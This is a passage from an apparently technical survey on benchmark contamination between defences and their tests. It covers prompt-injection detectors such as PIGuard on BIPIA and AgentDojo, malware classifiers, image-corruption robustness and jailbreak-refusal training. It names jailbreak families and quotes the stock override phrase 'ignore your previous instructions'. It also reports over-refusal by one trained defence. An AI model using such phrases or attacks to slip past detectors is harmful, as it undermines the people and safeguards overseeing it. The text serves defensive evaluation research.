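Narendra excluded AdvBench and HarmBench, two well-known sets of harmful requests, which had paraphrase rates of about 15% and 10% at 0.85. AdvBench had little 13-gram overlap, so an n-gram check alone would not have excluded it. WildJailbreak was excluded as "borderline" at about 3.5%, which is under the stated limit. Unless it failed on 13-grams, that was a judgement call. Narendra also excluded three harmless sources (OpenOrca, Safeguard and the harmless part of a dataset from the company Deepset),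 which failed on 13-grams because they contain templated text.

A 5% limit is defensible for outright duplicates. Suppose a detector catches a share p of unfamiliar attacks and all of the duplicates. If duplicates make up 5% of the test attacks, they raise its score by 0.05 × (1 − p), which is one percentage point when p = 80%. This calculation does not account for related attacks that the two measures fail to flag.

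The measures may well have missed some overlap. BIPIA, InjecAgent and AgentDojo all scored zero on every measure, but AgentDojo includes an attack template called "injecagent", which suggests that it borrowed a wrapper from InjecAgent. Even if that template was in the sample, a wrapper of twelve words or fewer around a new instruction would not have produced a shared 13-gram.

A larger gap is that the audit doesn't cover the training data of the guardrail whose vectors ESLD's classifier depends on. It compares only the prompts used to train and test the classifier itself, so a source absent from the classifier's training prompts can still resemble data used to train the guardrail. Narendra notes that WildGuard, one of the four guardrails tested, was fine-tuned on "a closely related data mix" to detect direct harmful requests.

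Excluding sources also discards well-known benchmarks along with their duplicates. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) instead groups every rewrite with its original and any near-duplicates (Jaccard similarity of 0.8 or more), then assigns each whole group to either training or testing. This keeps more data, but it only works for relationships that the researchers know about or can detect.

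### PIGuard and BIPIA

*Passing the Test You Trained On* (October 2026) audits PIGuard and shows how much a coverage figure depends on which attacks the evaluator counts. Liu searched PIGuard's published training data for the first 80 characters of each BIPIA attack string and the first 120 characters of each clean email, table or code answer.

| BIPIA attack strings in PIGuard's training data | Text attacks | Code attacks |
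|---|---|---|
| From BIPIA's training half | 65 of 75 | 6 of 50 |
| From BIPIA's test half | None of 75 | None of 50 |

PIGuard's training data covers 86.7% of the text attacks in BIPIA's training half, 28.4% of all 250 attack strings, and none of the attacks in the main test. The zero is correct for that test, but it is the most misleading of the three figures because the training data contains 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs (whole emails, tables and code answers, with and without planted attacks). Training on one half of a benchmark and testing on the other is normal practice, but the resulting score measures performance on material similar to the training data.

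PIGuard ranked first of fifteen detectors on that test, with 95.1% detection and 1% false alarms. Sheltron came second with 57.2%. On AgentDojo, PIGuard came thirteenth. The detectors' rankings on BIPIA and AgentDojo had a Kendall correlation of 0.01, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relationship. This matters to anyone choosing a product, because a 2025 comparison of nine open guardrails, cited by Liu, used BIPIA's email and table tasks and concluded that PIGuard detects planted instructions effectively.

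Liu also found clean BIPIA material in the training data: 0.3% of the tables, 22% of the code answers and 31% of the emails. The email overlap may also have helped PIGuard. An evaluator sets the threshold for 1% false alarms from scores on harmless inputs. If PIGuard has learned that certain emails are harmless, it will give them low scores, so the evaluator can lower the threshold and PIGuard will catch more attacks. Testing only on unseen attacks does not remove the familiar emails, and an audit that searches only for attack strings would miss them.

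Liu concludes that detectors work on inputs whose form resembles their training inputs, whether or not they were trained on the attack strings. The comparison with InjecAgent supports this, since PIGuard gained nothing from training on InjecAgent's instructions as short prompts. The results for Horizon-Labs, a detector trained partly on documents and tool responses with planted instructions, also support it. Liu searched the five public datasets that supplied those examples and found no BIPIA attack strings, AgentDojo templates or InjecAgent instructions, but Horizon-Labs still caught 82.2% of the attacks on AgentDojo and all of those planted in τ-bench, the best result on both.

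It is often fair to train a detector on data that resembles the test inputs in form, because a company that deploys a detector knows what its own agent's tool outputs look like. But the evidence that the BIPIA inputs in PIGuard's training data raise its score comes from comparing detectors that differ in many ways. Retraining PIGuard without those inputs would show how much they contribute.

### Families and samples

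An evaluator can check whether the defence has been exposed to the same families of attack, rather than matching individual items. The result depends heavily on whether the evaluator counts families or samples.

*PhantomCall* (2026) reports two measures of overlap for a malware classifier trained on programs from 2024 and tested on programs from 2025. Family overlap is the share of families in the test set that also occur in training, and sample coverage is the share of test samples that belong to these shared families. The paper uses two test sets, one for each setting of the classifier's false-alarm rate.

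| Test set | Families also in training | Family overlap | Sample coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% false-alarm setting | 49 of 66 | 74.2% | 97.1% |
| 1% false-alarm setting | 47 of 65 | 72.3% | 95.0% |

The gap arises because a few families supply most of the samples. For example, *EMBER2024* (2025), a large malware dataset, contains 6,787 labelled families, but 12 of them account for 34% of all its malicious files, while 3,124 have five files or fewer.

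The 17 unseen families in the 0.1% test set make up about a quarter of its families but only 2.9% of its labelled samples. A detector could miss all of those samples and still score 97.1%. Sample coverage is therefore the better guide to average performance on a similar mix of malware, while family overlap is more useful for judging a claim that a detector handles new kinds of malware. The same applies to a jailbreak test with thousands of prompts built from a handful of templates.

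Both measures exclude the 14% of samples in each test set that have no family label. If none of those belonged to a known family, sample coverage over all samples would fall to about 84% and 82%.

The names are not standard either. *Beyond the TESSERACT* (2025), a study of Android malware datasets, uses "family overlap" for the share of samples from known families, which *PhantomCall* calls sample coverage. A reader comparing the two papers by metric name could mistake 74% and 97% for measurements of the same quantity. Printing the formula beside each percentage avoids this.

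### False alarms and baselines

Two people working on the same problem will write some of the same things without copying. Measuring overlap can't separate this from leakage unless we have a baseline for how much independently written resources overlap.

Lorup (2026) met this difficulty in *Counterfactual Likelihood Tests for Indirect Influence in Private Reasoning Channels*, where a language model played both a proposer and a verifier. The proposer reasoned in private and then made a public statement, which the verifier could read. In a masked version of the model, the verifier had no direct access to the private reasoning. Lorup looked for leakage by searching for 4-grams that occurred in both the proposer's private text and the verifier's text. By this measure, the masked version showed 84% leakage. Lorup then read the matches and found that most came from both roles deriving the same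 equations and facts.

Lorup then removed every 4-gram that already appeared in the question or in earlier public statements. The corrected measure was 64% for a version without the mask and 54% for the masked one. This ten-point difference is weak evidence of leakage, but without the masked version for comparison, 64% would have looked like strong evidence.

A test with planted strings worked no better. Lorup inserted random text and absurd claims into the private reasoning and checked whether the verifier repeated them. The verifier never repeated them, even in the version where it could see them. A model that doesn't repeat a planted string may have seen it and ignored it.

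Lorup's most effective test replaced the proposer's private reasoning with reasoning from another problem, kept the public statement and the verifier's text unchanged, and measured whether the verifier's text became less likely. The text became less likely in 54.4% of cases without the mask and 13.6% with it. The replacement had to be the same length as the original, because otherwise a change in position alone could affect the result. Further tests showed that even with the mask, private reasoning still influenced the verifier indirectly through the model's internal representation of the public statement, so the masked version is not a perfect baseline for zero influence.

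An evaluator can make a similar swap with word lists. BERT's candidates for "On" cover 23.3% of the attacker's candidates for "On". BERT's candidates for "Private", "Team" and "Sets" cover 6.7%, 3.3% and 0% of that same attacker list, an average of 3.3%. So about 3 points come from common words such as "to" that appear on many lists, and the other 20 come from both methods generating substitutes for "On".

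Those 20 points are not evidence of copying either. The attacker's list comes from word vectors and the defender's from a language model, and neither was built from the other. For this word, a defender who knows nothing about the attacker's list would still reach 23.3% coverage. Coverage of 90% would be a reason to suspect a common source, but a figure near 23.3% would not.

As a baseline for any defence resource D, the evaluator can build or find a second resource, D₀, of the same size and on the same subject, without using anything from the attack. The excess coverage is the coverage by D minus the coverage by D₀. In the spelling example, the corrector built from list A covers 100% of the attack from list A, and one built from list B covers 10%, so the excess is 90 percentage points if the lists are equally long. The sizes need to match because adding items to a list can raise its coverage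 but never lower it. Where no independent resource exists, the evaluator can instead remove boilerplate and read a sample of the matches, which takes less work.

False alarms in an overlap check can lead developers to delete useful training data. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), which describes a guardrail, reports that a stricter rule for deleting training examples that resembled test items removed too many harmless Russian examples on the same topics as harmful ones. A guardrail needs such examples to learn that a sensitive topic alone is not an attack. At the stage that supplied most of the data, the developers therefore deleted only exact matches and flagged near matches for a later check.

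### When the training data are secret

All of these measures require access to the defence's data, which is rare. Of the fifteen detectors Liu tested, only PIGuard and Horizon-Labs have enough published information for an audit. *PhantomCall* gives attack-family figures for one of its three classifiers, because the researchers who trained the other two did not disclose their data despite repeated requests.

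Developers can check their own training data for overlap with test sets. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* compares 736,803 training texts with its benchmarks and reports overlap with 21.3% of the 1,964 test prompts in Aegis-2.0, a safety dataset. Only 176 of the 1,964 prompts, about 9%, were word-for-word matches, so including looser matches more than doubled the figure. The paper also states that one of its test sets was not scanned and that the remaining overlap in that set is unknown.

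*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for training language models to refuse harmful requests. The main text states that the evaluation prompts do not overlap with the training corpora, and the contamination analysis is in an appendix. Readers need the matching rule to know what "no overlap" means, because the count can differ greatly between exact and looser matches.

If developers publish only part of their data, the coverage computed from that part is a lower bound on the true coverage, because unpublished items can add matches but cannot remove any. The published part does not give an upper bound. Jaccard similarity computed from the same part is not a bound in either direction, because unpublished items can raise or lower it.

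When a detector's training data are unavailable, a high benchmark score could reflect leakage or skill. Wolf Defender, another detector in Liu's comparison, caught 73.8% of the attacks on AgentDojo. Its documentation reports an evaluation on a benchmark built from AgentDojo's attacks, but its training data are private, so outsiders cannot tell whether those attacks also influenced its training.

Comparing dates can sometimes rule out a source of leakage. Liu used Llama-3.1-8B, a general language model, as an additional detector, and it caught 55.3% of the attacks. Its training data end in December 2023, six months before AgentDojo was released, so it cannot have memorised the attacks from AgentDojo. Its training data could still have included similar wording from elsewhere, since AgentDojo's templates use stock phrases such as "ignore your previous instructions".

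## Measuring similarity between image transformations and image sets

A program can match and count the items in word lists and prompts. An image transformation, such as a blur or a change of colour, is a procedure, so an evaluator has to compare the images it produces.

Such comparisons matter in tests of how well image classifiers cope with corruptions, which are distortions such as noise, blur, fog and compression. Two standard tests, CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, apply 15 corruptions at five levels of severity to images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. There is usually no attacker, but corruptions, like an attack, change inputs so that the classifier fails. A common defence is data augmentation, or training on altered copies of the training images. Training on the test corruptions would make the test trivial, so researchers remove them from the augmentations.

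Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, show that removing identical transformations is not enough. They trained several CIFAR-10 classifiers, each with one type of augmentation that overlaid randomly varied copies of an image, and tested them on motion blur, which none of the augmentations included. Colour changes didn't help, but geometric augmentations made the classifiers much better at handling motion blur, because overlaid copies of an image shifted by different amounts look like a blur.

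### The minimal sample distance

To measure this kind of resemblance, Mintun and colleagues start with a classifier trained with only the default augmentation. Its last hidden layer turns an image x into a vector, h(x). They describe a transformation t by how far it moves that vector on average:

f(t) = the average of h(t(x)) − h(x) over a fixed sample of images x

Subtracting h(x) removes much of what depends on the image's content and leaves the effect of the transformation. Two transformations are similar if their vectors are close together.

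A corruption has many versions, since a motion blur can be long or short and run in any direction. Mintun and colleagues therefore average f over a sample of versions to get a corruption mean, c̄. An augmentation scheme also produces many different transformations, but they don't average those. They look for the one nearest to the corruption:

minimal sample distance = the smallest value of ‖f(a) − c̄‖ over the sampled augmentations a

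Real feature vectors have many dimensions, but two are enough for an example. Suppose the corruption mean is at (3, 4) and a scheme produces three augmentations.

| Augmentation's position | Distance from the corruption mean |
|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 5 |
| (3, 3) | 1 |
| (−5, 1) | 8.5 |

The minimal sample distance is 1. The mean of the three augmentations is about (−0.67, 1.33), which is 4.5 from the corruption mean, so comparing the means would make the scheme look largely unrelated to the corruption. If the defender drops the augmentation at (3, 3), the minimal distance rises from 1 to 5, while the distance between the means rises only from 4.5 to 6.5.

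Whether the nearest sample or the mean is the better guide depends on how classifiers learn. Mintun and colleagues tested this by training on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise, which scatters bright pixels over the image, and testing on impulse noise alone. As they reduced the share of impulse noise in the mixture, the distance between the means grew linearly. The error and the minimal sample distance both stayed low until the share was almost zero. They expected this because neural networks can often memorise rare training examples.

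A second experiment used AugMix, which chains and overlays common image transformations. Mintun and colleagues drew 100,000 of its transformations, sorted them by closeness to the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, and trained classifiers on small subsets. Training on about 1,000 randomly chosen transformations worked as well as training on the roughly 5 million that AugMix normally supplies. Training on only the closest ones improved accuracy by about one percentage point, and training on only the most distant ones reduced it by about five. So a defender can't dismiss an augmentation that resembles the test corruptions just because it is rare in training.

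Like coverage, the minimal sample distance does not change when the defence's resources also contain unrelated material, but it does depend on their size. Comparing two schemes is therefore fair only if both have the same number of samples. Mintun and colleagues used 100,000 per scheme.

### Does similarity predict the error?

For the main experiment, Mintun and colleagues trained classifiers with every subset of nine basic transformations, five geometric and four affecting colour, giving 512 augmentation schemes. For each scheme they measured the distance to each of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C and the classifier's error on that corruption. They calculated Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if ordering the schemes by distance gives the same order as ordering them by error, and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

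The correlation was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions. It was highest for impulse noise, at 0.90, and motion blur, at 0.86. Computing the distances with a different network gave much the same pattern, though most of the correlations were slightly lower.

This kind of correlation could arise even if similarity had no effect on the error, because a scheme built from more transformations produces more varied images, and variety might reduce both the distance and the error. But variety can't easily explain why particular transformations matter for particular corruptions. Schemes that included "solarize", which adds bright pixels, were much closer to impulse noise but hardly any closer to motion blur. Schemes that included horizontal shifts showed the opposite pattern. The earlier motion-blur experiment also found that only the geometric augmentations reduced the error.

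Patch Gaussian is an augmentation that adds random noise to square patches of an image. By this measure, it is close to the noise corruptions, as expected, but also to glass blur. Despite its name, glass blur shuffles pixels at random, which makes it look like noise.

### ImageNet-C-bar

If an augmentation helps because it resembles the test corruptions, it should help less against corruptions it does not resemble. To check this, Mintun and colleagues built a second benchmark, ImageNet-C-bar (written with a bar over the C).

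They adapted 30 new corruptions from image filters and noise patterns available online, keeping every image recognisable to a person, and assembled 100,000 candidate test sets of ten corruptions each. Stronger distortions tend to lie further away, so choosing by distance alone would have favoured the hardest corruptions. They therefore accepted only candidates on which a classifier trained with default augmentation had nearly the same average error as on ImageNet-C.

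For each candidate set, Mintun and colleagues averaged the distance from each new corruption to the nearest one in ImageNet-C. Here they used the distance between means, because they were comparing one corruption with another. The ten corruptions that contributed most to the distance became ImageNet-C-bar. They include checkerboard patterns, sparkles and the rippling light seen through water. The team fixed this procedure before looking at how the augmentation schemes performed, so they did not pick corruptions to make any scheme look bad.

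The table gives the average error on both benchmarks for the methods the researchers trained themselves. Gains are relative to default augmentation. AutoAugment uses combinations of edits that an algorithm selected for accuracy on ordinary images, and Stylized-ImageNet repaints training images in other visual styles.

| Training method | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on ImageNet-C-bar | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on ImageNet-C-bar |
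|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default augmentation | 58.1% | 57.7% | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 points | 2.0 points |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 52.4% | 55.8% | 5.7 points | 1.9 points |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 points | 5.3 points |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 points | 1.1 points |

AugMix and Patch Gaussian perform almost equally well on ImageNet-C, but on the new corruptions AugMix keeps about 60% of its gain and Patch Gaussian about 12%. Someone choosing between them using only ImageNet-C would miss this difference.

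The default classifier's error barely changes, but Mintun and colleagues selected the corruptions to have that effect, so this result can't rule out that the new corruptions are harder for stronger models in particular. As a control, they tested five models that owe their robustness mainly to other things, such as a different architecture or a much larger training set. Three had errors 2.3 to 3.4 points lower on ImageNet-C-bar, and the other two had errors 0.1 and 1.1 points higher. The models differ in too many ways for a precise comparison, but these results don't suggest that the new benchmark is generally harder.

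Some robustness clearly carried over. The combination of AugMix and DeepAugment, which alters images by disturbing a neural network's internal representation of them, had the lowest error of any augmentation method on both benchmarks. Its error rose from 41.0% on one benchmark to 48.3% on the other, still 9.4 points below the default classifier's. The model's developers had already trained it with different settings, so part of the difference may not come from augmentation. Mintun and colleagues suggest that broad augmentation schemes generalise better because they are more likely to produce something similar to a new corruption.

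The result for Stylized-ImageNet is harder to interpret because it lost two-thirds of its gain, although repainted images don't look much like any of the corruptions. Mintun and colleagues suspect it mainly helps with corruptions that affect fine texture, which are less common in the new set. If so, a defence can lose much of its gain on a new test for reasons this measure of similarity does not capture.

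### Where the measure fails

The minimal sample distance predicted error poorly for three corruptions, with rank correlations of 0.27 for changes in brightness, 0.33 for JPEG compression and 0.35 for pixelation. Mintun and colleagues think brightness may be difficult because it is a single property that already varies widely between images, so the network's features may not represent it well. The correlation was higher for fog, at 0.68 across the 512 schemes, but the distance from AutoAugment to fog did not predict AutoAugment's error.

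The most awkward failure is blue sample noise, a new corruption that scatters dark pixels over the image. It is much like impulse noise, which is in ImageNet-C, but the measure placed the two far apart, perhaps because impulse noise adds bright pixels instead. As a result, a benchmark meant to contain only dissimilar corruptions included blue sample noise.

Mintun and colleagues also built a CIFAR-10 version of the new benchmark, on which Patch Gaussian reduced the average error from 27.1% to 23.8%. All of this apparent gain on "dissimilar" corruptions came from blue sample noise, the only one that was not really dissimilar, where the error fell from 42.9% to 9.0%. Averaged over the other nine corruptions, the error was 25.5% with Patch Gaussian and 25.4% without it.

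The ImageNet results are nearly as fragile. Without blue sample noise and the checkerboard, the error would be 57.4% for the default classifier, 57.3% for AutoAugment and 57.2% for Patch Gaussian. AugMix would still improve on the default by about three points, with an error of 54.3%.

If the measured distance is too large, a matched test looks mismatched, and the evaluator overstates how much of the gain remains under mismatch. Reading the results for each corruption separately and looking at a few sample images can help catch this error, especially where a single corruption accounts for most of the improvement.

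### Synthetic images that resemble the test set

A defence's training images can also resemble the test images. RobustBench is a public leaderboard of image classifiers that resist adversarial attacks. In its best-known test, an attack searches for the changes to a CIFAR-10 image that are most likely to fool the classifier, altering each pixel by at most 8/255 of the full range. The main defence is adversarial training, in which developers run a similar attack during training and teach the classifier to label the altered images correctly. This works better with more images, and CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 for training, so developers began adding synthetic ones.

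In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) used image generators trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set to produce a million new images, which an ordinary classifier labelled. They then adversarially trained networks on a mixture of original and generated images. With images from a diffusion model, which creates pictures by removing noise step by step, one network's accuracy under attack rose from 54.4% to 60.7%. A larger network with 100 million generated images reached 66.1%.

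Pan, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RobustBench*, argue that such scores may overstate robustness. They report that large synthetic datasets resemble the test images much more closely in a feature space than the original training images do. The test images that benefit most from synthetic training are those with the closest synthetic counterparts. In their ablation, training on a small fraction of the synthetic images, such as the 1% most similar to the test set, gave robustness comparable to training on all of them. The model in effect trains on near-duplicates of the test images, which they call an "Implicit Information Advantage".

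This is overlap with the test set. The synthetic images cannot contain the attack's pixel changes, because the attack computes them afresh for each classifier. The problem would therefore be closer to test contamination than to knowledge leakage. Like leakage, though, it would inflate the leaderboard score of a defence that is robust only on familiar inputs.

### Leakage or coverage of the distribution?

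The findings of Pan and colleagues can also be explained without leakage. A generator that has learned what CIFAR-10 images look like will produce images similar to those in the test set, because the test set also consists of CIFAR-10 images. If it produces enough of them, some will be very similar to test images.

The number of images matters because a search for the nearest image takes a minimum, as the minimal sample distance does. If images were points scattered evenly in a space of d dimensions, the typical distance from a test image to the nearest of n others would shrink in proportion to n^(−1/d). Going from 50,000 images to a million would shorten it by 95% in one dimension and by 26% in ten, even if no test image had leaked. Pan and colleagues agree about the mechanism, attributing the similarity to the random generation of very large datasets. The dispute is over whether the similarity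 makes the score misleading.

Gowal and colleagues removed the effect of set size by taking 10,000 images each from the training set, the test set and a generator's output. They then found the nearest neighbour of every generated image among all the others. If the generator had memorised its training images, all of these neighbours would be in the training set. For the diffusion model, 29.29% of the neighbours were training images, 29.17% were test images and the rest were other generated images. Its output was about equally close to the training images and to the test images, which were not used to train it, as one would expect if it had learned the distribution instead of copying examples.

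Closeness to the test set doesn't explain the size of the gain very well either. The generator StyleGAN2 produced almost as many images whose nearest neighbour was a test image (27.22%) as the diffusion model did, but it raised accuracy under attack by 3.7 points, compared with 6.3 for the diffusion model. Gowal and colleagues also generated extremely blurry images from a simple statistical model of each class. Only 0.22% of these had a test image as their nearest neighbour, yet they added 0.93 points. Near-duplicates can't be responsible for that gain, though it is small and comes from an experiment with two training runs per setting.

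There is also a theoretical reason to want synthetic images that resemble real ones. Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models*, define the robustness of a classifier on a distribution as the average distance from an image to the nearest input that the classifier gets wrong. They prove that, if the classes are equally common in both distributions:

|robustness on synthetic images − robustness on real images| ≤ W

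W, the conditional Wasserstein distance, measures how far, on average, the synthetic images of each class would have to move for their distribution to match the real one. If a classifier has a robustness of 1.0 on synthetic images and W is 0.2, its robustness on real images is at least 0.8. The theorem concerns the full distribution of real images rather than a test set, so a generator can make W small without producing images close to any particular test image.

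W is difficult to compute, so Sehwag and colleagues approximate it by training a second classifier, called a discriminator, to tell synthetic images from real ones while an adversary alters both. The smaller the alterations needed to push the discriminator's accuracy towards 50%, the closer the two sets are. They ranked seven generators this way, and the ranking exactly matched the one based on the accuracy under attack of classifiers trained on each generator's images. A ranking based on nearest neighbours was wrong by two places on average. The sample is small, but the result suggests that the resemblance between whole distributions matters more than a few close matches.

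The 1% ablation is weaker counterevidence than it first seems, because finding the synthetic images most similar to the test set requires using the test set. The selected 1% therefore contains test information that the full dataset did not, and a classifier trained on it is contaminated even if the original was clean. The ablation shows that images close to the test set are enough to produce a high score. Testing whether the high score depends on them would require removing the closest 1%, training on the other 99%, and comparing the result with that of removing a random 1%.

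Sehwag and colleagues also tried selecting synthetic images by their resemblance to real images in general. This improved accuracy under attack by an average of only 0.2 to 0.5 points over random selection, depending on the type of attack. If a small selection works far better when the selector can consult the test images, that is evidence of how valuable test information is, and developers who train on the whole synthetic dataset don't have that information.

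The correlation between similarity and benefit is equally ambiguous. If a generator supplies many side views of white lorries, for example, a classifier should become more robust on such views in general, including those that aren't in any test set.

The generator's training data is therefore more informative than the similarity itself. *Synthetic Data and the Rise of Spiky Intelligence*, a study of language models, finds that synthetic data close to a benchmark can inflate scores as much as training on the test questions. It detects this by checking whether the synthetic data widen the gap between a model's scores on the benchmark and on a separate set of questions that require the same abilities. The models with inflated scores also did much worse on a set of mathematics problems after the researchers changed the setting but kept the solution steps. A check based on embeddings detected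 the problem less reliably than one based on gradients, which measures whether two examples would change the model in similar ways.

The same comparison would help settle the argument over RobustBench. On new images collected in the same way as CIFAR-10, the gain should be about as large if the synthetic images only cover the distribution, and smaller if near-duplicates inflate the score. Gowal and colleagues report a similar comparison, using generated images instead of new real ones. A classifier trained only on a million diffusion images was 5.7 points more accurate under attack on unseen diffusion images than on the CIFAR-10 test set. The test images had no special advantage, although generated images may be easier to classify.

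On this evidence, coverage is the better explanation for most of the gain from synthetic images, provided that the training and test sets contain no near-duplicates of each other and that developers do not choose the generator or its settings by looking at test scores. A generator trained on near-duplicates of test images could reproduce the test images themselves.

Similarity between a defence and its test is more worrying for corruptions than for image sets. CIFAR-10's test images are a sample of a larger population, so a defence that is close to them because it covers that population should be about as close to the next sample. The 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C are a hand-picked list, so a defence that is close to them may not be close to a sixteenth.

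Even legitimate coverage supports claims only about the distribution it covers. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) attributes improvements on CIFAR-10 to model size and the amount and quality of synthetic data, which fits the coverage explanation. It also cites evidence that changing the distribution of the images, without changing what they show, can drastically alter a model's robustness, even after retraining. Training on a million synthetic CIFAR-10 images may therefore make a classifier more robust across the CIFAR-10 distribution but do little for its robustness on photographs from another source.

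## Testing the defence on attacks built from other resources

If a defence shares a resource with the attack used to test it, its robustness gain might depend on that sharing. To find out, an evaluator has to remove the shared resource and measure the gain again. When Li and colleagues did this with synonym sets, the replacement synonyms were also worse, so the gain could have dropped because of the lost overlap or the poorer synonyms. Swapping the resources in both directions helps to separate these causes.

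### The crossed design

The evaluator starts with two resources of the same kind, A and B, such as misspelling lists collected by different people. They use the same procedure to build a defence and an attack from each, then run both attacks against both defences. G(A,B) is the gain of the defence built from A against the attack built from B, so the first letter always refers to the defence. These figures are invented:

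| | Attack built from A | Attack built from B |
|---|---|---|
| Defence built from A | 40 points | 14 points |
| Defence built from B | 18 points | 36 points |

In this notation, the reuse effect is:

reuse effect = [G(A,A) + G(B,B)] / 2 − [G(A,B) + G(B,A)] / 2

Here the matched average is 38 points and the mismatched average is 16, so the reuse effect is 22 points.

An evaluator who built only the first defence would have seen its gain fall by 26 points, from 40 to 14. With only the second, the fall would have been 18 points. The falls differ because the attacks are not equally hard to defend against, with an average gain across both defences of 29 points against attack A and 25 against attack B. This four-point difference increases the first defence's fall and reduces the second's by the same amount, so it cancels out when the crossed design averages the two falls.

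The same cancellation works whenever the differences are additive. Suppose each gain is the sum of a common amount, the strength of the defence, the ease of defending against the attack and, in matched tests only, a bonus r for sharing. Each defence and each attack appears once in the two matched tests and once in the two mismatched tests, so subtracting the mismatched average from the matched average cancels the first three terms and leaves r.

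Failure rates without a defence cancel too, provided that both defences protect the same system. The reuse effect is then the average failure rate in the two mismatched tests minus the average in the two matched tests, all with a defence in place. If these four rates have independent standard errors of s, the reuse effect also has a standard error of s. With failure rates near 30%, s is about 1.4 points for 1,000 attacks per test and 4.6 points for 100, so 100 attacks are too few to distinguish a five-point reuse effect from noise. Neither figure includes chance differences between training runs, so the evaluator should build each defence several times.

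Belinkov and Bisk's French translation experiment already had all four cells, although they measured BLEU instead of attack success. Its reuse effect is 19.4 BLEU points, nearly all of the average matched gain of 20.2.

Even with all four cells, the 19.4 points include any benefit of training on the right kind of error as well as any benefit of sharing particular errors. To isolate the second benefit, an evaluator could randomly split one list into halves and use them as A and B. The halves would contain the same kind of error and be about equally difficult, so any reuse effect would have to come from the shared entries. Testing both defences on a third list containing a different kind of error would then show how much more of the gain disappears.

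### When the differences do not cancel

Many defences remove a share of an attack's failures, not a fixed number of points. In that case, differences in strength multiply and the crossed design can report a reuse effect where there is none. In this invented example, neither defence benefits from sharing:

| | Attack A: 80% success without a defence | Attack B: 20% success without a defence |
|---|---|---|
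| Defence A removes 90% of failures from either attack | 72 points | 18 points |
| Defence B removes 30% of failures from either attack | 24 points | 6 points |

The matched average is 39 points and the mismatched average is 21, so the false reuse effect is 18 points. In general, the false effect is half of (u_A − u_B) × (k_A − k_B), where u is an attack's success rate without a defence and k is the share of failures that a defence removes. It disappears if the two attacks or the two defences are equally strong. If the stronger attack shares its resource with the weaker defence, the false effect is negative and can hide real reuse.

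One solution is to make the attacks equally strong before the test, for example by allowing more edits for the weaker attack. Another is to repeat the calculation using the share of failures that the defence removes. In the example, the matched and mismatched averages are then both 60%, so the false effect is zero. If the two calculations disagree about a real defence, the evaluator should report both.

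Overlap between A and B causes a different error: the crossed design underestimates the reuse effect, because the "mismatched" tests are partly matched. If each resource contains 40% of the other's entries, and the benefit of sharing is proportional to coverage, the design would find only 60% of the full effect. A small measured effect is therefore reassuring only if the two resources have little in common.

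### Changing the defence's resource

Few researchers run all four tests. A smaller experiment keeps the test attacks fixed and changes only the resources used to build the defence. Both versions of the defence face the same attacks, so attack difficulty can't explain the result, but one version may be better for reasons unrelated to sharing resources with the attack.

In *CHASE*, Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for jailbreaks, prompts that get a language model to answer requests it would normally refuse. With no jailbreak templates to start from, an attacker model learned by trial and error to rewrite harmful requests so that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct would answer them. The researchers then trained Llama to refuse the successful rewrites. They trained a second defence with the same base model and settings, but replaced the rewrites with prompts from PAIR, a published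 attack family.

They tested both defences on PAIR and four other families of attack: TAP, AutoDAN, PAP and translation into less widely used languages. On their measure, StrongREJECT, a refusal scores 0 and a fully specific, convincing harmful answer scores 1. Training on the learned rewrites reduced the mean score by 43.2%, from 0.479 to 0.272. Training on PAIR reduced it by 28.6%. That defence sharply reduced the score on PAIR itself but was much weaker against AutoDAN, TAP and PAP.

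The PAIR-trained defence's 28.6% average reduction includes the matched test on PAIR, so its average reduction on the four mismatched families must have been smaller. The defence trained on the learned rewrites reduced the PAIR score by only 28.3% on one set of requests and 19.9% on the other, less than for any other family except translation. Markasserithodi and colleagues attribute this to PAIR's repeated adjustments in response to refusals. These adjustments may make PAIR harder to resist, but the PAIR-trained defence's success against PAIR suggests that training on the attack also matters.

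Unless both defences are tested on the learned rewrites, the fourth cell is empty and the reuse effect can't be calculated. The rewrites may also be better training material. They are less independent of the published families than they seem, because the attacker started as Hermes 4, a general language model whose training data may have included published jailbreaks.

Not all of the 43.2% is useful robustness, either. The defence trained on the rewrites answered all 100 ordinary harmless prompts, but it complied with only 44.4% of the safe prompts in XSTest, which tests for excessive refusal. It complied with 8% of safe prompts set in games or fiction. Many jailbreaks use fictional settings, so a model that refuses most prompts involving fiction will resist several attack families. To compare two defences fairly, researchers would need to train both to the same rate of wrongful refusal.

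In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) controlled for the effect of changing a defence's resources. One of the jailbreak detectors they studied, MTK, compares a language model's internal representation of a prompt with those of 1,600 reference prompts, half of them harmful. They replaced 200 of the harmful references with prompts resembling SAA, an attack family that adds a suffix to a request. None of these prompts was in the test. As a control, they replaced the same 200 references with ordinary harmful prompts. After each change, they refitted the detector and reset its threshold to allow 5% false alarms.

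| Language model | SAA detected: original references | SAA detected: ordinary replacements | SAA detected: SAA-like replacements | Other 11 families: ordinary replacements | Other 11 families: SAA-like replacements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 100% | 78.9% | 72.7% |
| Vicuna | 1.1% | 0.9% | 100% | 55.9% | 49.2% |
| Llama-2 | 4.0% | 0.0% | 70.6% | 55.5% | 56.4% |
| Mistral | 43.8% | 35.7% | 32.4% | 41.7% | 9.5% |

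On three of the four models, adding prompts of the attack's own type to the reference set turned near-total failure into good or perfect detection. Ordinary replacements, used as a control, did not have this effect. On Llama-2, adding SAA-like prompts lowered average detection of the other attack families from 61.0% to 56.4%. Ordinary replacements lowered it slightly more, so the drop is not evidence that SAA-like prompts in particular weaken detection.

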